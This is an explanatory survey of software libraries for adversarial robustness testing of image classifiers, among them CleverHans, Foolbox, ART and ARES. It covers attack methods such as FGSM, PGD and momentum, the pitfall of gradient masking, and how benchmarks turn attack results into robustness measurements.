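# Software libraries for measuring adversarial robustness: general toolkits, face recognition benchmarks and the design of extensible ones

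## Adversarial examples and the need for shared attack code

Adversarial robustness libraries are software packages that attack a machine-learning model with small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs and measure how often the model fails. The best-known general ones, among them CleverHans, Foolbox and ARES, were developed around image classifiers, which assign a picture a label such as "panda". Others, such as FACESEC and RobFR, are for face recognition, where attackers have different aims and success is measured differently.

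An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Researchers had shown by 2004 that such inputs exist for simple spam filters, according to the taxonomy of attacks by the US standards institute NIST (2025). *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) later introduced the name. It describes changes to ordinary photographs that a viewer could hardly see but that made an image network label every one of them "ostrich". Random noise does far less damage. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, noise of 0.3 per pixel made one of the paper's small networks misclassify 4.3% of images. Changes computed for that network averaged only 0.065 per pixel and made it misclassify every image.

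### The attack as an optimisation problem

A classifier f comes with a loss, L(f(x), y): a number that is small when the model gives input x its correct label y, and that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the loss small. An attack leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to make the loss large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put many earlier attacks into this one form:

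maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ in S

Here S is the set of changes the attacker may make. Without this limit the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a bus, and "bus" would then be the correct label.

The set S is part of a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) argues that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular label (a targeted attack). A malware author, for example, wants malicious programs to be labelled harmless, not the reverse. The size of the change matters little for malware, as long as the program still does its harm. Most work on images, however, limits the size of the change to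 a perturbation budget, ε, whose meaning depends on how size is measured.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three usual measures, all of them norms, that is, ways of giving a list of numbers a single length:

- l-0 counts the pixels that change.
- l-2 is straight-line distance: square each pixel's change, add the squares, take the root.
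- l-∞ (l-infinity) is the largest change to any one pixel.

In a three-pixel image, the change (0.03, −0.04, 0) has an l-0 size of 2, an l-2 size of 0.05 and an l-∞ size of 0.04. The change (0, 0.05, 0) has the same l-2 size, but it alters only one pixel and has an l-∞ size of 0.05. An l-∞ budget of 0.045 therefore allows the first change but not the second, while an l-0 budget of one pixel does the opposite. None of these norms matches human perception well: shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible but can be a very large change by all three.

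### One step and many steps

The simplest attack in every general library is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

The gradient ∇ₓL contains one number per pixel that measures how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Taking the sign keeps only whether each number is positive or negative, so every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

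Suppose a model computes the score s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ from an image's three pixels and classifies the image as "cat" when s is positive and "dog" when it is negative. The image (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) shows a cat, and its score of 0.1 makes the model narrowly correct. With the standard logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ˢ), the gradient at this image is about (−0.95, +1.43, −0.48). Under an l-∞ budget of 0.05, each pixel can move by 0.05 in the direction of its gradient's sign, which gives the new image (0.45, 0.45, 0.25). The score falls to −0.2, the loss rises from 0.64 to 0.80, and the model classifies the image as "dog".

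If a linear score has weights of sizes 2, 3 and 1, changing each input by ε = 0.05 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 0.05 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.3. This effect is the core of Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score can shift by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of inputs even though no input changes by more than ε. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. At ε = 0.007, the value they used to make a network mislabel a panda, a linear score could shift by more than a thousand times the average weight size. Random noise raises the score at some pixels and lowers it at others, so the effects mostly cancel.

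For a linear model like the cat-and-dog one, FGSM is exact: no other change within the same l-∞ budget does more harm. Neural networks are curved, and a gradient computed at the original image may point the wrong way a short distance off. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)))

The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves any point outside the permitted set to the nearest point inside it. For an l-∞ budget, projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. On the cat image with α = 0.02, the first step gives (0.48, 0.42, 0.28), with a score of −0.02, which is already classified as "dog". The third step would reach (0.44, 0.46, 0.24), which is 0.06 away from the start, so projection moves it back to (0.45, 0.45, 0.25). PGD ends at the same point as FGSM here because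 the signs of a linear model's gradient never change. On a real network the signs do change, so the extra steps make the attack stronger.

Mądry and colleagues also started each run of the attack at a random point within the perturbation budget. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, across 100,000 starts around each of five test images per dataset. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

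### Fixed budgets and smallest changes

FGSM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks: the user sets ε, and the attack does as much damage as it can inside it. A minimum-perturbation attack looks for the smallest change that makes the model fail:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y

Szegedy and colleagues originally formulated the problem as finding the smallest change to an input that makes the model predict a chosen wrong label. They could not solve this exactly for a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the change's size and the loss for the chosen label, and searched for the weighting that gave the smallest successful change. Carlini and Wagner's attacks refine this approach.

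To bring the cat image's score down to zero, the attacker must change every pixel by about 0.017 (0.1 divided by 6), move the image an l-2 distance of about 0.027 (0.1 divided by √14), or brighten the middle pixel alone by about 0.033. Any larger change in the same direction flips the label.

A fixed-budget attack either succeeds or fails on each image at one ε, and the share of successes is the attack success rate. A minimum-perturbation attack produces a distance for each image, which determines the outcome at every budget. Neither kind is stronger in general, but an 80% success rate cannot be compared directly with a median distance of 0.02.

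### Attacks without access to the model

All the attacks described so far need gradients, so they are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the model's internals. A black-box attacker has no such access but may query the model. NIST calls a black-box attack score-based if it uses the model's confidence scores and decision-based if it uses only the final label. It uses "gray-box" for cases between white-box and black-box, such as an attacker who knows a network's architecture but not its parameters. Researchers usually test against white-box attacks because they represent the worst case. A defence that holds against an attacker who knows everything should also hold against one who knows less, but the reverse does not follow.

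A transfer attack is a black-box attack that can do without queries. The attacker makes adversarial examples on a substitute model and tries them on the target. This works surprisingly often, even between networks with different training data. But the better an attack exploits its substitute, the worse its examples may travel. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, explained this as overfitting: repeated small steps climb into some quirk of the substitute's loss that other networks lack. Their remedy was to keep a running total g of past gradients and step in the direction of its sign:

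gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y) / ‖∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The division rescales each gradient so that the absolute values of its entries add up to 1, and μ sets how much of the accumulated gradient carries over to the next step. Suppose one pixel's rescaled gradient is +0.5 at the first step and −0.2 at the second. Plain iteration reverses the pixel's direction at the second step, but with μ = 1 the total is still +0.3, so the pixel keeps moving the same way. This makes the path steadier and less likely to end in a quirk of the loss surface. Dong and colleagues found that successive changes pointed in more similar directions with momentum than without.

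They tested it on 1,000 photographs with an l-∞ budget of 16 on the usual 0–255 pixel scale. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks more than a hundred transfer methods, including the same attacks at the same budget but with a different source network, ResNet-50. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the Inception columns taken from Dong and colleagues and the ResNet-50 columns from Wang and colleagues.

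| Attack | Inception v3 on itself | Inception v3 to Inception v4 | ResNet-50 on itself | ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | ResNet-50 to ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 72.3 | 28.2 | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 |
| Iterative, ten steps | 100.0 | 22.8 | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 |
| Iterative with momentum | 100.0 | 48.8 | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 |

In both experiments, plain iteration works better than a single step on the network used to craft the examples, but worse on other networks. Adding momentum makes the iterative attack transfer better than FGSM, though the gain depends heavily on the pair of networks. It is about 20 points from Inception v3 to Inception v4, but only about 3 from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 or to ViT, a vision transformer with a quite different design. Attacking several substitutes at once helps more. When Dong and colleagues ran the momentum attack on three networks together, 87.9% of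 the resulting examples fooled Inception v3, which they had held out. A newer gradient-based method, GRA, reaches 84.6% on VGG-16 and 46.3% on ViT in the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, so a library whose best transfer attack is the 2017 momentum method will make many models look safer than they are.

### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack shows that a model is not robust on that input, since anyone can feed it the changed image and see the wrong label. A failed attack does not show that the model is robust, because it may have missed an adversarial example within the budget. Carlini and Wagner describe an attack as giving an upper bound on a model's robustness, while a lower bound requires a mathematical proof. Such proofs are hard to obtain for all but small networks, and they generally cover only the specific inputs examined.

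The cat-and-dog model shows how easily an attack can miss an adversarial example that exists. Multiplying the model's weights by 10,000 changes none of its decisions, because every score keeps its sign, but it raises the cat image's score to 1,000. The gradient of the loss there is proportional to roughly e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the image unchanged and the attack fails. The model appears robust, although (0.45, 0.45, 0.25) still fools it. Researchers call this gradient masking. A transfer attack from the unscaled model would expose it, which is why Carlini and colleagues recommend transfer attacks even to evaluators who have full access to the model.

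Published defences have failed this way. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote three new attacks, each for a different norm, that succeeded on 100% of images, which showed that the defence had left adversarial examples that the earlier attacks failed to find.

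One way to tell the two explanations apart is to test the attack on a model that is certain to be vulnerable. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, build such a model from the defence under study. They keep all its layers except the last, sample points well inside the budget around an image and points on the budget's edge, and train a new last layer to separate the two groups. Every edge point is therefore an adversarial example. They run the defence's original attack on this altered model and compare it with random guessing to gauge how hard the task is. For eleven of thirteen published defences, the original evaluation failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger attacks. A defence whose evaluation fails the test could still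 be robust, but that evaluation gives no reason to think so.

The strength of an attack also depends on the defence. Carlini and colleagues consider off-the-shelf attacks with default settings insufficient for testing any new defence, and call for adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence.

### Libraries, benchmarks and leaderboards

An attack can perform poorly because the method is weak or because the code has a mistake. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues' *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) identified two previously unknown kinds of failure that affected many popular implementations. If each laboratory writes its own PGD, a model may score well in one and badly in another only because the attack code differs. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues' *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, first issued in 2016, gives this as the reason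 for providing standard implementations in CleverHans. The report's printed formula for FGSM could itself lead to such a difference, because it leaves out the sign function. A programmer who followed it on the cat image would change the middle pixel by 0.071, which exceeds the budget of 0.05.

Papernot and colleagues also wrote that researchers who use the library can be assured that high accuracy corresponds to a robust model. This claim is too strong, because even a correct implementation of FGSM fails on the rescaled cat-and-dog model. Shared code does make results comparable and remove one source of error.

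CleverHans is an attack library. It provides attacks and a common interface to models, while users supply and prepare their own test data. A benchmark specifies the models, data, threat model and scoring method, so that different people's results are comparable. A leaderboard is a public ranking of benchmark results that its maintainers update as new entries arrive. Entries can be attacks as well as models. AttackBench, which Cinà, Pintor and colleagues describe in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), ranks implementations of attacks by how close each comes to the smallest changes that any of them found.

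## What CleverHans, Foolbox and other general libraries contain

General attack libraries differ in scope, but an attack call goes through much the same stages in all of them. The user supplies a trained model, some labelled inputs and a perturbation budget, and the attack returns changed inputs. In Foolbox, a Python library under development since 2017, four lines run a PGD attack at three l-∞ budgets:

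```python
prep = dict(mean=[0.5, 0.5, 0.5], std=[0.25, 0.25, 0.25], axis=-3)
fmodel = foolbox.PyTorchModel(net, bounds=(0, 1), preprocessing=prep)
attack = foolbox.attacks.LinfPGD()
raw, clipped, success = attack(fmodel, images, labels, epsilons=[0.01, 0.03, 0.1])
```

### One attack call, from model to returned examples

`PyTorchModel` is a model wrapper, which is code that gives every model the same interface so that one attack can run on all of them. Wrappers exist because researchers write networks in several frameworks with different commands, mainly PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. The `bounds` setting gives the range of valid pixel values. Without it, an attack could push a white pixel above 1 and produce an invalid image.

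The preprocessing setting matters because the budget refers to the original pixels, while most image networks work on normalised pixels (the original value minus a mean, divided by a spread). With the numbers above, a pixel of 0.25 becomes −1. If the user normalised the images before attacking them, a budget of 0.03 would allow a real change of only 0.0075 (0.03 × 0.25), and clipping to the range 0–1 would turn every pixel darker than 0.5 into mid-grey. The wrapper prevents both errors by normalising inside the model and carrying the gradient back through that step. Torchattacks, a PyTorch-only library, has no such wrapper. Kim (2020), in *Torchattacks*, tells users to keep images between 0 and 1 and to add normalisation to the model as a layer, which has the same effect.

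An attack also needs certain outputs from the model, and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) defines them explicitly (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*). Every classifier must have a `predict` function that returns a table of scores, with one row per input and one column per class. Black-box attacks use only these scores. White-box attacks also need the gradient of the loss or, in some cases, a separate gradient for each class. With 1,000 classes, the class gradients for one 224-by-224 colour photograph have about 150 million entries. DeepFool, which moves an input towards the nearest class boundary, uses class gradients, and CleverHans lets the user limit how many classes it considers.

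The scores can be probabilities or logits, the raw numbers that a network computes before a final step turns them into probabilities. Carlini and Wagner's attacks work on logits. To make a model choose the label t, ART's version of their attack minimises the size of the change plus a weighted penalty:

penalty = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′) + κ, 0 )

Zᵢ is the logit for class i, and κ is the margin by which the attacker wants the target's logit to exceed the highest of the others. If the logits are 4 for cat, 2 for fox and 1 for dog, and the target is dog with κ = 0, the penalty is 3. It reaches zero when dog's logit equals the highest of the others. This kind of penalty would avoid the gradient masking on the rescaled cat-and-dog model, because the difference between two logits keeps a large gradient there. This advantage is lost if the model returns only probabilities, so a library that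 requires logits, such as Adversarial Library (AdvLib), depends on the user to supply them.

Attacks on classifiers also take one label per input, and libraries differ in which label they use. Foolbox and Torchattacks use the labels that the user passes in. For an untargeted attack, ART uses the model's own prediction by default. Nicolae and colleagues advise against supplying the true label because of "label leaking", in which a change computed from the true label can reveal that label, and a model trained on such changes learns to detect it. With ART's default, an attack can correct a mistake that the model made on the original image. For example, if the cat-and-dog model gives a cat a score of −0.1, it classifies the image as "dog". FGSM then pushes the image away from "dog", and with a budget of 0.05 the score rises to +0.2. The model now classifies the image correctly, so a simple count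 of right answers after the attack would include it.

The Foolbox call returns the attack's raw output, a version clipped to the budget, and a success flag for each image at each budget, so 1,000 images and three budgets produce 3,000 flags. An image that the model misclassified before the attack counts as a success for the attack. One minus the success rate is therefore the robust accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly under attack. The three budgets give three points on a robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against the budget.

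The returned images hold decimal numbers, while ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Saving an adversarial example as a picture can shift each value by about 0.002, and Papernot and colleagues warn that some successful changes are too small for that format to store. Torchattacks has an option to return whole numbers, so the user can check whether an example still fools the model after rounding.

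### CleverHans

CleverHans is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' body language. *Foolbox Native* (Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) calls CleverHans the first adversarial attack library, but *AdversariaLib* (2016) makes the same claim for another package, which contained a single gradient attack from 2013.

Version 2.1.0, which Papernot and colleagues documented, provided eleven attacks as reference implementations. Besides FGSM, PGD, the momentum attack and Carlini and Wagner's l-2 attack, they included some that look for different things:

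- The Jacobian-based saliency map attack changes only a few pixels. At each step it picks those that most raise the target label's score while lowering the other scores.
- Feature adversaries make the network's internal representation of one image resemble that of another, at a layer the user chooses, instead of aiming at a label.
- SPSA needs no gradient. It estimates one by moving the input slightly in random directions and measuring how the loss changes.

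In that version, calling an attack's `generate` function did not yet compute an adversarial example. TensorFlow 1 worked in two stages: a program first described the whole calculation as a graph and then ran it. `generate` added the attack to the graph and returned a placeholder for the result. This suited adversarial training, a defence that mixes adversarial examples into the training data. The user passed the placeholder to the training function, which then minimised the average of two losses:

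½ · L(f(x), y) + ½ · L(f(x′), y)

The attack was part of the computation graph, so TensorFlow recomputed the adversarial input x′ against the current model at each training step. This prevented the model from memorising a fixed set of attacked images.

Papernot and colleagues ask researchers who report results from CleverHans to state the library version, the attack and all its settings, and how they prepared the data. Their example sentence reports 97.9% accuracy under FGSM with an ε of 0.3, using v2.1.0, but omits the norm. The current instructions, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, have a new example sentence that specifies a "max-norm eps", meaning an l-∞ budget.

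Most software projects raise the first part of their version number only when a change breaks other people's programs. CleverHans also raises it when a bug fix alters any accuracy figure that someone might have reported. Results from versions 2.0 and 2.1 should therefore be comparable, but results from 2.1 and 3.0 may not be. A researcher comparing a new model with a published one should use the version that produced the published figure, even if a newer one exists.

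Up to version 3.1.0, CleverHans ran on TensorFlow 1 and could also attack models built with Keras, a simpler layer on top of TensorFlow. Version 4.0.0, still the latest, dropped TensorFlow 1 and supports PyTorch, JAX and TensorFlow 2. Each framework has its own folder of code, so PGD for PyTorch and PGD for JAX are separate implementations. The maintainers give priority to PyTorch, so an attack can exist for one framework and not for the others. A description such as "CleverHans 4.0.0, PGD" is therefore incomplete without the framework.

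### Foolbox and the EagerPy rewrite

Foolbox separates three choices that other libraries often build into the attack: the model, the criterion (what counts as success) and the distance (how to measure the change). Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark of black-box attacks, give a general formula for decision-based attacks that shows the same division:

minimise D(x, x′) subject to Ω(f(x′), y) = 1

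The model is f, the distance is D, and the criterion Ω equals 1 when the attack succeeds. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, and a targeted attack succeeds if it outputs the label the attacker chose. Passing plain labels to Foolbox, as in the call above, selects the untargeted criterion. Users can also write their own criterion, which returns yes or no for each image. For example, it could count a photo-tagging model as fooled only when the correct tag drops out of the model's top five.

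The separation does not hold for every attack. Decision-based attacks work with any criterion because they use only its yes-or-no result. PGD needs a loss that rises smoothly towards success, which a yes-or-no test does not supply. Foolbox's built-in PGD has a loss for "any wrong label" and one for "this particular label", so to use it with the top-five test, the user would also have to write a suitable loss.

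The original Foolbox could already attack models from several frameworks by using NumPy, the standard Python package for arrays of numbers. NumPy runs on a computer's main processor, but networks usually run on a graphics processor, so data had to travel between the two during the attack, and the main processor did much of the arithmetic. According to Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues, ART adopted this slow design, while AdverTorch gained speed by supporting only PyTorch.

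Foolbox 3, released in 2020, avoids the choice between speed and breadth. Its developers rewrote every attack on top of EagerPy, a package they created for the purpose. EagerPy builds on the fact that PyTorch and TensorFlow 2 had both come to use eager execution, in which each operation runs as soon as the program reaches it, with no graph to build first (Rauber, Bethge and Brendel, 2020). The frameworks still differed in vocabulary and in how programs obtain gradients. PyTorch uses commands that mark an input, run the calculation backwards and read off the result. TensorFlow records operations on a "tape". JAX takes a function and returns another function that computes its gradient.

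EagerPy wraps each framework's array in an object with a common set of operations, which it passes on to the framework, so the data stay on the graphics processor. For gradients, it copies JAX's approach and reimplements it for the other two frameworks. A programmer writes a loss such as the sum of squares once, and for the input (1, 2, 3) EagerPy returns the value 14 and the gradient (2, 4, 6) in all three frameworks. Automatic tests check that the frameworks give the same results before the developers accept a change. A new attack therefore needs only one version, whereas in CleverHans 4 it would need three.

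Foolbox's developers describe version 3 as "much faster than Foolbox 1 and 2", but neither paper about the rewrite gives timings. The gain comes from processing whole batches of images together and no longer copying data back and forth during attacks. The developers list PyTorch 1.10 and TensorFlow 2.6, both several years old, among the versions tested with the current release, 3.3.4, and say newer ones should work.

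### ART and threats other than evasion

All the attacks so far are evasion attacks, which change an input to a finished model. ART covers three more threats, and IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* presents version 1.4 as the first release to bring all four together:

- Poisoning changes the training data. The attacker may want to lower accuracy in general or to plant a backdoor, so that the model fails only when a chosen pattern appears.
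- Extraction copies a model by sending it queries and learning from the answers.
- Inference reveals something about the training data. A membership attack, for example, tests whether a given patient's record was used to train a medical model, which could reveal that the patient has the disease in question.

A perturbation budget and a success rate do not describe these threats. A membership attack, for example, changes no input, and its success depends on how often it guesses correctly.

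ART also accepts models that are not neural networks, such as decision trees, support vector machines and Gaussian processes. Its basic classifier class only makes predictions, and other classes add gradients, access to a network's internal layers, or access to the trees inside a tree-based model. A decision tree's output jumps at each threshold and is constant in between, so PGD cannot use its gradient. ART has a separate attack for trees, and black-box attacks also work on them.

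A second layer of wrappers changes the predictions or gradients that an attack gets from a model. One replaces the true gradient with an estimate from repeated predictions, which turns a white-box attack into a simulated black-box one. Another averages predictions and gradients over random rotations or other transformations, which helps attacks on defences that rely on randomness and produces adversarial examples that still work when photographed. The wrapped model can also include a defence such as JPEG compression. ART then computes the gradient through the defence, or approximates it if the defence has no gradient, so the attack takes the defence into account.

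ART's attacks do not always match the originals. Its FGSM can search for a minimum perturbation by raising ε in fixed steps until the label changes. On the cat image, with steps of 0.01, the score falls from 0.1 to 0.04 and then to −0.02, so the search returns 0.02, although the true threshold is about 0.017. ART's version of Carlini and Wagner's l-2 attack uses a different optimiser from the original. These differences are another reason to report the library along with the attack.

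NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* records that in 2025 ART dropped TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, along with any tools that existed only for them, and added recent YOLO models, which locate objects in images. The latest version, 1.20.1, dates from 7 July 2025, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation now lists separate NumPy, PyTorch and TensorFlow versions of PGD, the duplication that EagerPy was meant to end.

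### Torchattacks, AdvLib, DeepRobust and SecML

The remaining libraries cover less than ART or focus on different uses. Torchattacks is for people who already have a PyTorch classifier and want to run an attack in two lines of code. AdvLib is for researchers who need recent white-box attacks. Of the fifteen classification attacks it lists, thirteen search for minimum perturbations and two, PGD and a self-tuning variant, work within a fixed perturbation budget. AdvLib can also measure perturbations with distances designed to approximate human vision, including one for colour differences, and it counts an attack's forward and backward passes through the model.

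AdvLib is also unusual in attacking segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image as road, car, sky and so on. An attack can succeed on some pixels and fail on others, so AdvLib uses a threshold. By default, it counts an attack as successful when at least 99% of the pixels under attack have the label the attacker wants or, in an untargeted attack, a wrong one. Users can apply a mask to leave out pixels that have no correct label.

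*DeepRobust* (2020) presents a PyTorch library of attacks and defences for images and graphs. In a graph, such as a network of citations between papers, an attacker adds or removes links instead of changing pixels.

SecML comes from a computer security group, and its scope reflects this. *secml* (Melis, Demontis et al., 2019) describes evasion and poisoning attacks on classical models as well as neural networks, and built-in "security evaluation curves", another name for robustness curves. The library can also show which features or training examples contributed most to a decision. It handles sparse data, in which most values are zero. Its example is Android malware, where an app may use a few dozen of many thousands of possible features, and storing all the zeros would waste memory.

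| Library and version | Models | Attacks | Defences | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans 4.0.0 | Neural-network classifiers | Evasion | Some, mainly adversarial training | PyTorch, JAX, TensorFlow 2 |
| Foolbox 3.3.4 | Neural-network classifiers | Evasion | None | PyTorch, JAX, TensorFlow 2 |
| ART 1.20.1 | Classifiers of many kinds, object detectors, speech recognisers, generative models | Evasion, poisoning, extraction, inference | Input preprocessing, adversarial training, detection, certification and others | PyTorch, TensorFlow 2, Keras, scikit-learn, XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost, GPy |
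| Torchattacks 3.5.1 | Image classifiers | Evasion | None | PyTorch |
| AdvLib 0.2.8 | Image classifiers, segmentation models | Evasion, white-box only | None | PyTorch 2.0 or later |
| DeepRobust | Image classifiers, graph networks | Evasion, poisoning of graphs | For images and graphs | PyTorch |
| SecML 0.15.6 | Classical classifiers, neural networks | Evasion, poisoning | Classifiers that reject doubtful inputs | scikit-learn, PyTorch |

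Libraries that share a label in the table can differ greatly. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning, found that ART had more poisoning attacks and defences than any other library, while SecML's poisoning attacks worked only on support vector machines, logistic regression and ridge regression. SecML accepts neural networks, but its own attacks could not poison them.

SecML can also run attacks from Foolbox and CleverHans, but the CleverHans attacks require CleverHans below 3.1, TensorFlow 1 and Python below 3.8. The same group now develops SecML-Torch, a PyTorch library (version 1.4) that connects to Foolbox and AdvLib. SecML-Torch can run several attacks on each input and keep the worst result, which gives a better estimate of robustness than any single attack. For poisoning, it has backdoors and label flipping, in which the attacker gives training examples wrong labels.

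### Adding models, attacks and goals

Programmers extend ART mainly through estimators, its name for wrapped models. By writing a class with `predict` and the gradient functions, they can run ART's existing gradient attacks on a new kind of classifier. Black-box attacks do not require a new class, because a ready-made one wraps any Python function that returns class scores, including one that sends images to a remote service. Object detectors and speech recognisers have their own estimator classes because their outputs do not fit a table with one row of class scores per input.

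Attacks are easy to add to Torchattacks because the programmer only has to extend its `Attack` class and write one function, `forward`, that takes images and labels and returns adversarial images, as *Adversarial Attacks for PyTorch* shows. The new attack inherits functions for choosing targets and saving results. AdvLib has no such class, and its attacks are ordinary functions of a model, inputs and labels. This makes them easy to read and copy, but each author has to repeat more code.

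Both designs treat an attack as a single unit. Zheng and colleagues object that a programmer who wants to change one step must then define the whole procedure again. BlackboxBench instead splits attacks into interchangeable blocks. Its transfer attacks transform the input, calculate a gradient, turn the gradient into a direction and take a step. The momentum attack differs from plain iteration only in how it chooses the direction, so it needs only one new block. A user can combine that block with another author's input transformation without rewriting either. SecML-Torch similarly lets users of white-box attacks replace the loss, the optimiser or the rule that limits the change to the input. This suits adaptive attacks, which often keep a standard attack loop and replace the loss with one designed for the defence under test.

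## How ARES and RobustBench turn attacks into measurements

An attack library returns changed images and flags showing whether each attack succeeded. A benchmark turns these into measurements of a model's robustness. ARES, from Tsinghua University, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard, both do this for image classifiers. ARES plots curves, while RobustBench ranks models by a single number.

### Success rates, accuracies and distances

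Take N test images, where yᵢ is the correct label of image xᵢ and A(xᵢ, ε) is the image that an attack returns within budget ε. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, the study behind ARES, measure a model's accuracy under attack as the share of attacked images that it still labels correctly:

robust accuracy = (number of images with f(A(xᵢ, ε)) = yᵢ) / N

For an untargeted attack, they compute the success rate over only the M images that the model classified correctly before the attack:

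attack success rate = (number of images with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(A(xᵢ, ε)) ≠ yᵢ) / M

For a targeted attack, the success rate is the share of all N images that end up with the attacker's chosen label. Foolbox's flags also count images that the model misclassified before the attack, so the same run can produce two different success rates.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy more strictly, as the share of images that the model labels correctly under every change the budget allows. This includes no change at all, so an image the model misclassified before the attack never counts as correct, even if the attack happens to correct it. Because attacks can miss adversarial examples, the accuracy a benchmark reports may be higher than this figure but never lower.

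If dᵢ is the minimum perturbation that an attack finds for image xᵢ, or 0 if the model already gets the image wrong, then:

robust accuracy at ε = (number of images with dᵢ > ε) / N

Plotting this against ε gives the robustness curve. The median minimum perturbation is roughly the budget at which the attack succeeds on half the images.

Suppose attack A finds minimum perturbations of 0, 2, 5, 9 and 14 (in 255ths of the pixel range) on five images, and attack B finds 0, 6, 11, 7 and 20 on the same five. Keeping the smaller perturbation for each image gives 0, 2, 5, 7 and 14. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent.

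| Budget (255ths) | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Attack B | 80 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Stronger attack on each image | 80 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

At a budget of 8, each attack defeats two of the four images that the model classified correctly. Both attacks therefore have a success rate of 50% and leave 40% robust accuracy, although the median is 5 for A and 7 for B. A fails on the fourth image, which B defeats with a perturbation of 7, and B fails on the third, which A defeats with a perturbation of 5. Using both attacks lowers robust accuracy to 20%.

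### Why the strongest attack counts

An attacker can try several methods and use whichever works, so 20% is the better measure of the model's security. Averaging over attacks, as the earlier benchmark DeepSec did, would give 40% here, and adding weak attacks would make the model look safer. If a third attack never succeeded, its 80% would raise the average to 53%, although the model would be no safer. Taking the worst result for each image avoids this because an extra attack can never raise the figure.

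The example also shows why a weaker attack can be worth running. B doesn't lower accuracy more than A at any budget, but it makes the model fail on the fourth image, which halves the robust accuracy at a budget of 8. A reader who saw only the two curves might miss this and drop B.

Robust accuracy is based on the worst change to each image, but it is averaged over the test set. A model with 70% robust accuracy may therefore fail much more often on one class than on another.

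### ARES

Dong and colleagues wrote their own platform because each existing library had fewer than ten of the attacks they wanted, none offered robustness curves, and none used the original trained models for the defences. They called it RealSafe in slides from 2020, also titled *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, and later renamed it ARES, for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Safety.

The study covers 15 attacks and 16 defences. It counts FGSM, the momentum attack and BIM (essentially PGD without the random start) twice each, as white-box and as transfer attacks. Two of the 16 defences are actually ordinary networks, included for comparison. Half of the models classify CIFAR-10's tiny photographs into ten classes, and the other half classify ImageNet's larger photographs into 1,000. The threat models combine targeted and untargeted goals, l-∞ and l-2 budgets, and four levels of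 access: white-box, transfer, score-based and decision-based. Where a defence hid or randomised its gradient, the white-box attacks used an approximate or averaged one.

To draw a curve for a fixed-budget attack, ARES searches for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds by repeatedly halving the range in which it could lie. This assumes that an attack that works at one budget also works at larger ones. FGSM can break this assumption because it moves every pixel by the full ε, so a larger ε may carry an image past the region where the model fails. For FGSM, Dong and colleagues therefore scan the possible budgets before halving the range. They also plot a second kind of curve against the number of attack steps or queries. It distinguishes a model whose accuracy falls to zero after 10 steps from one whose accuracy falls to zero after 100, even though both end with the same accuracy.

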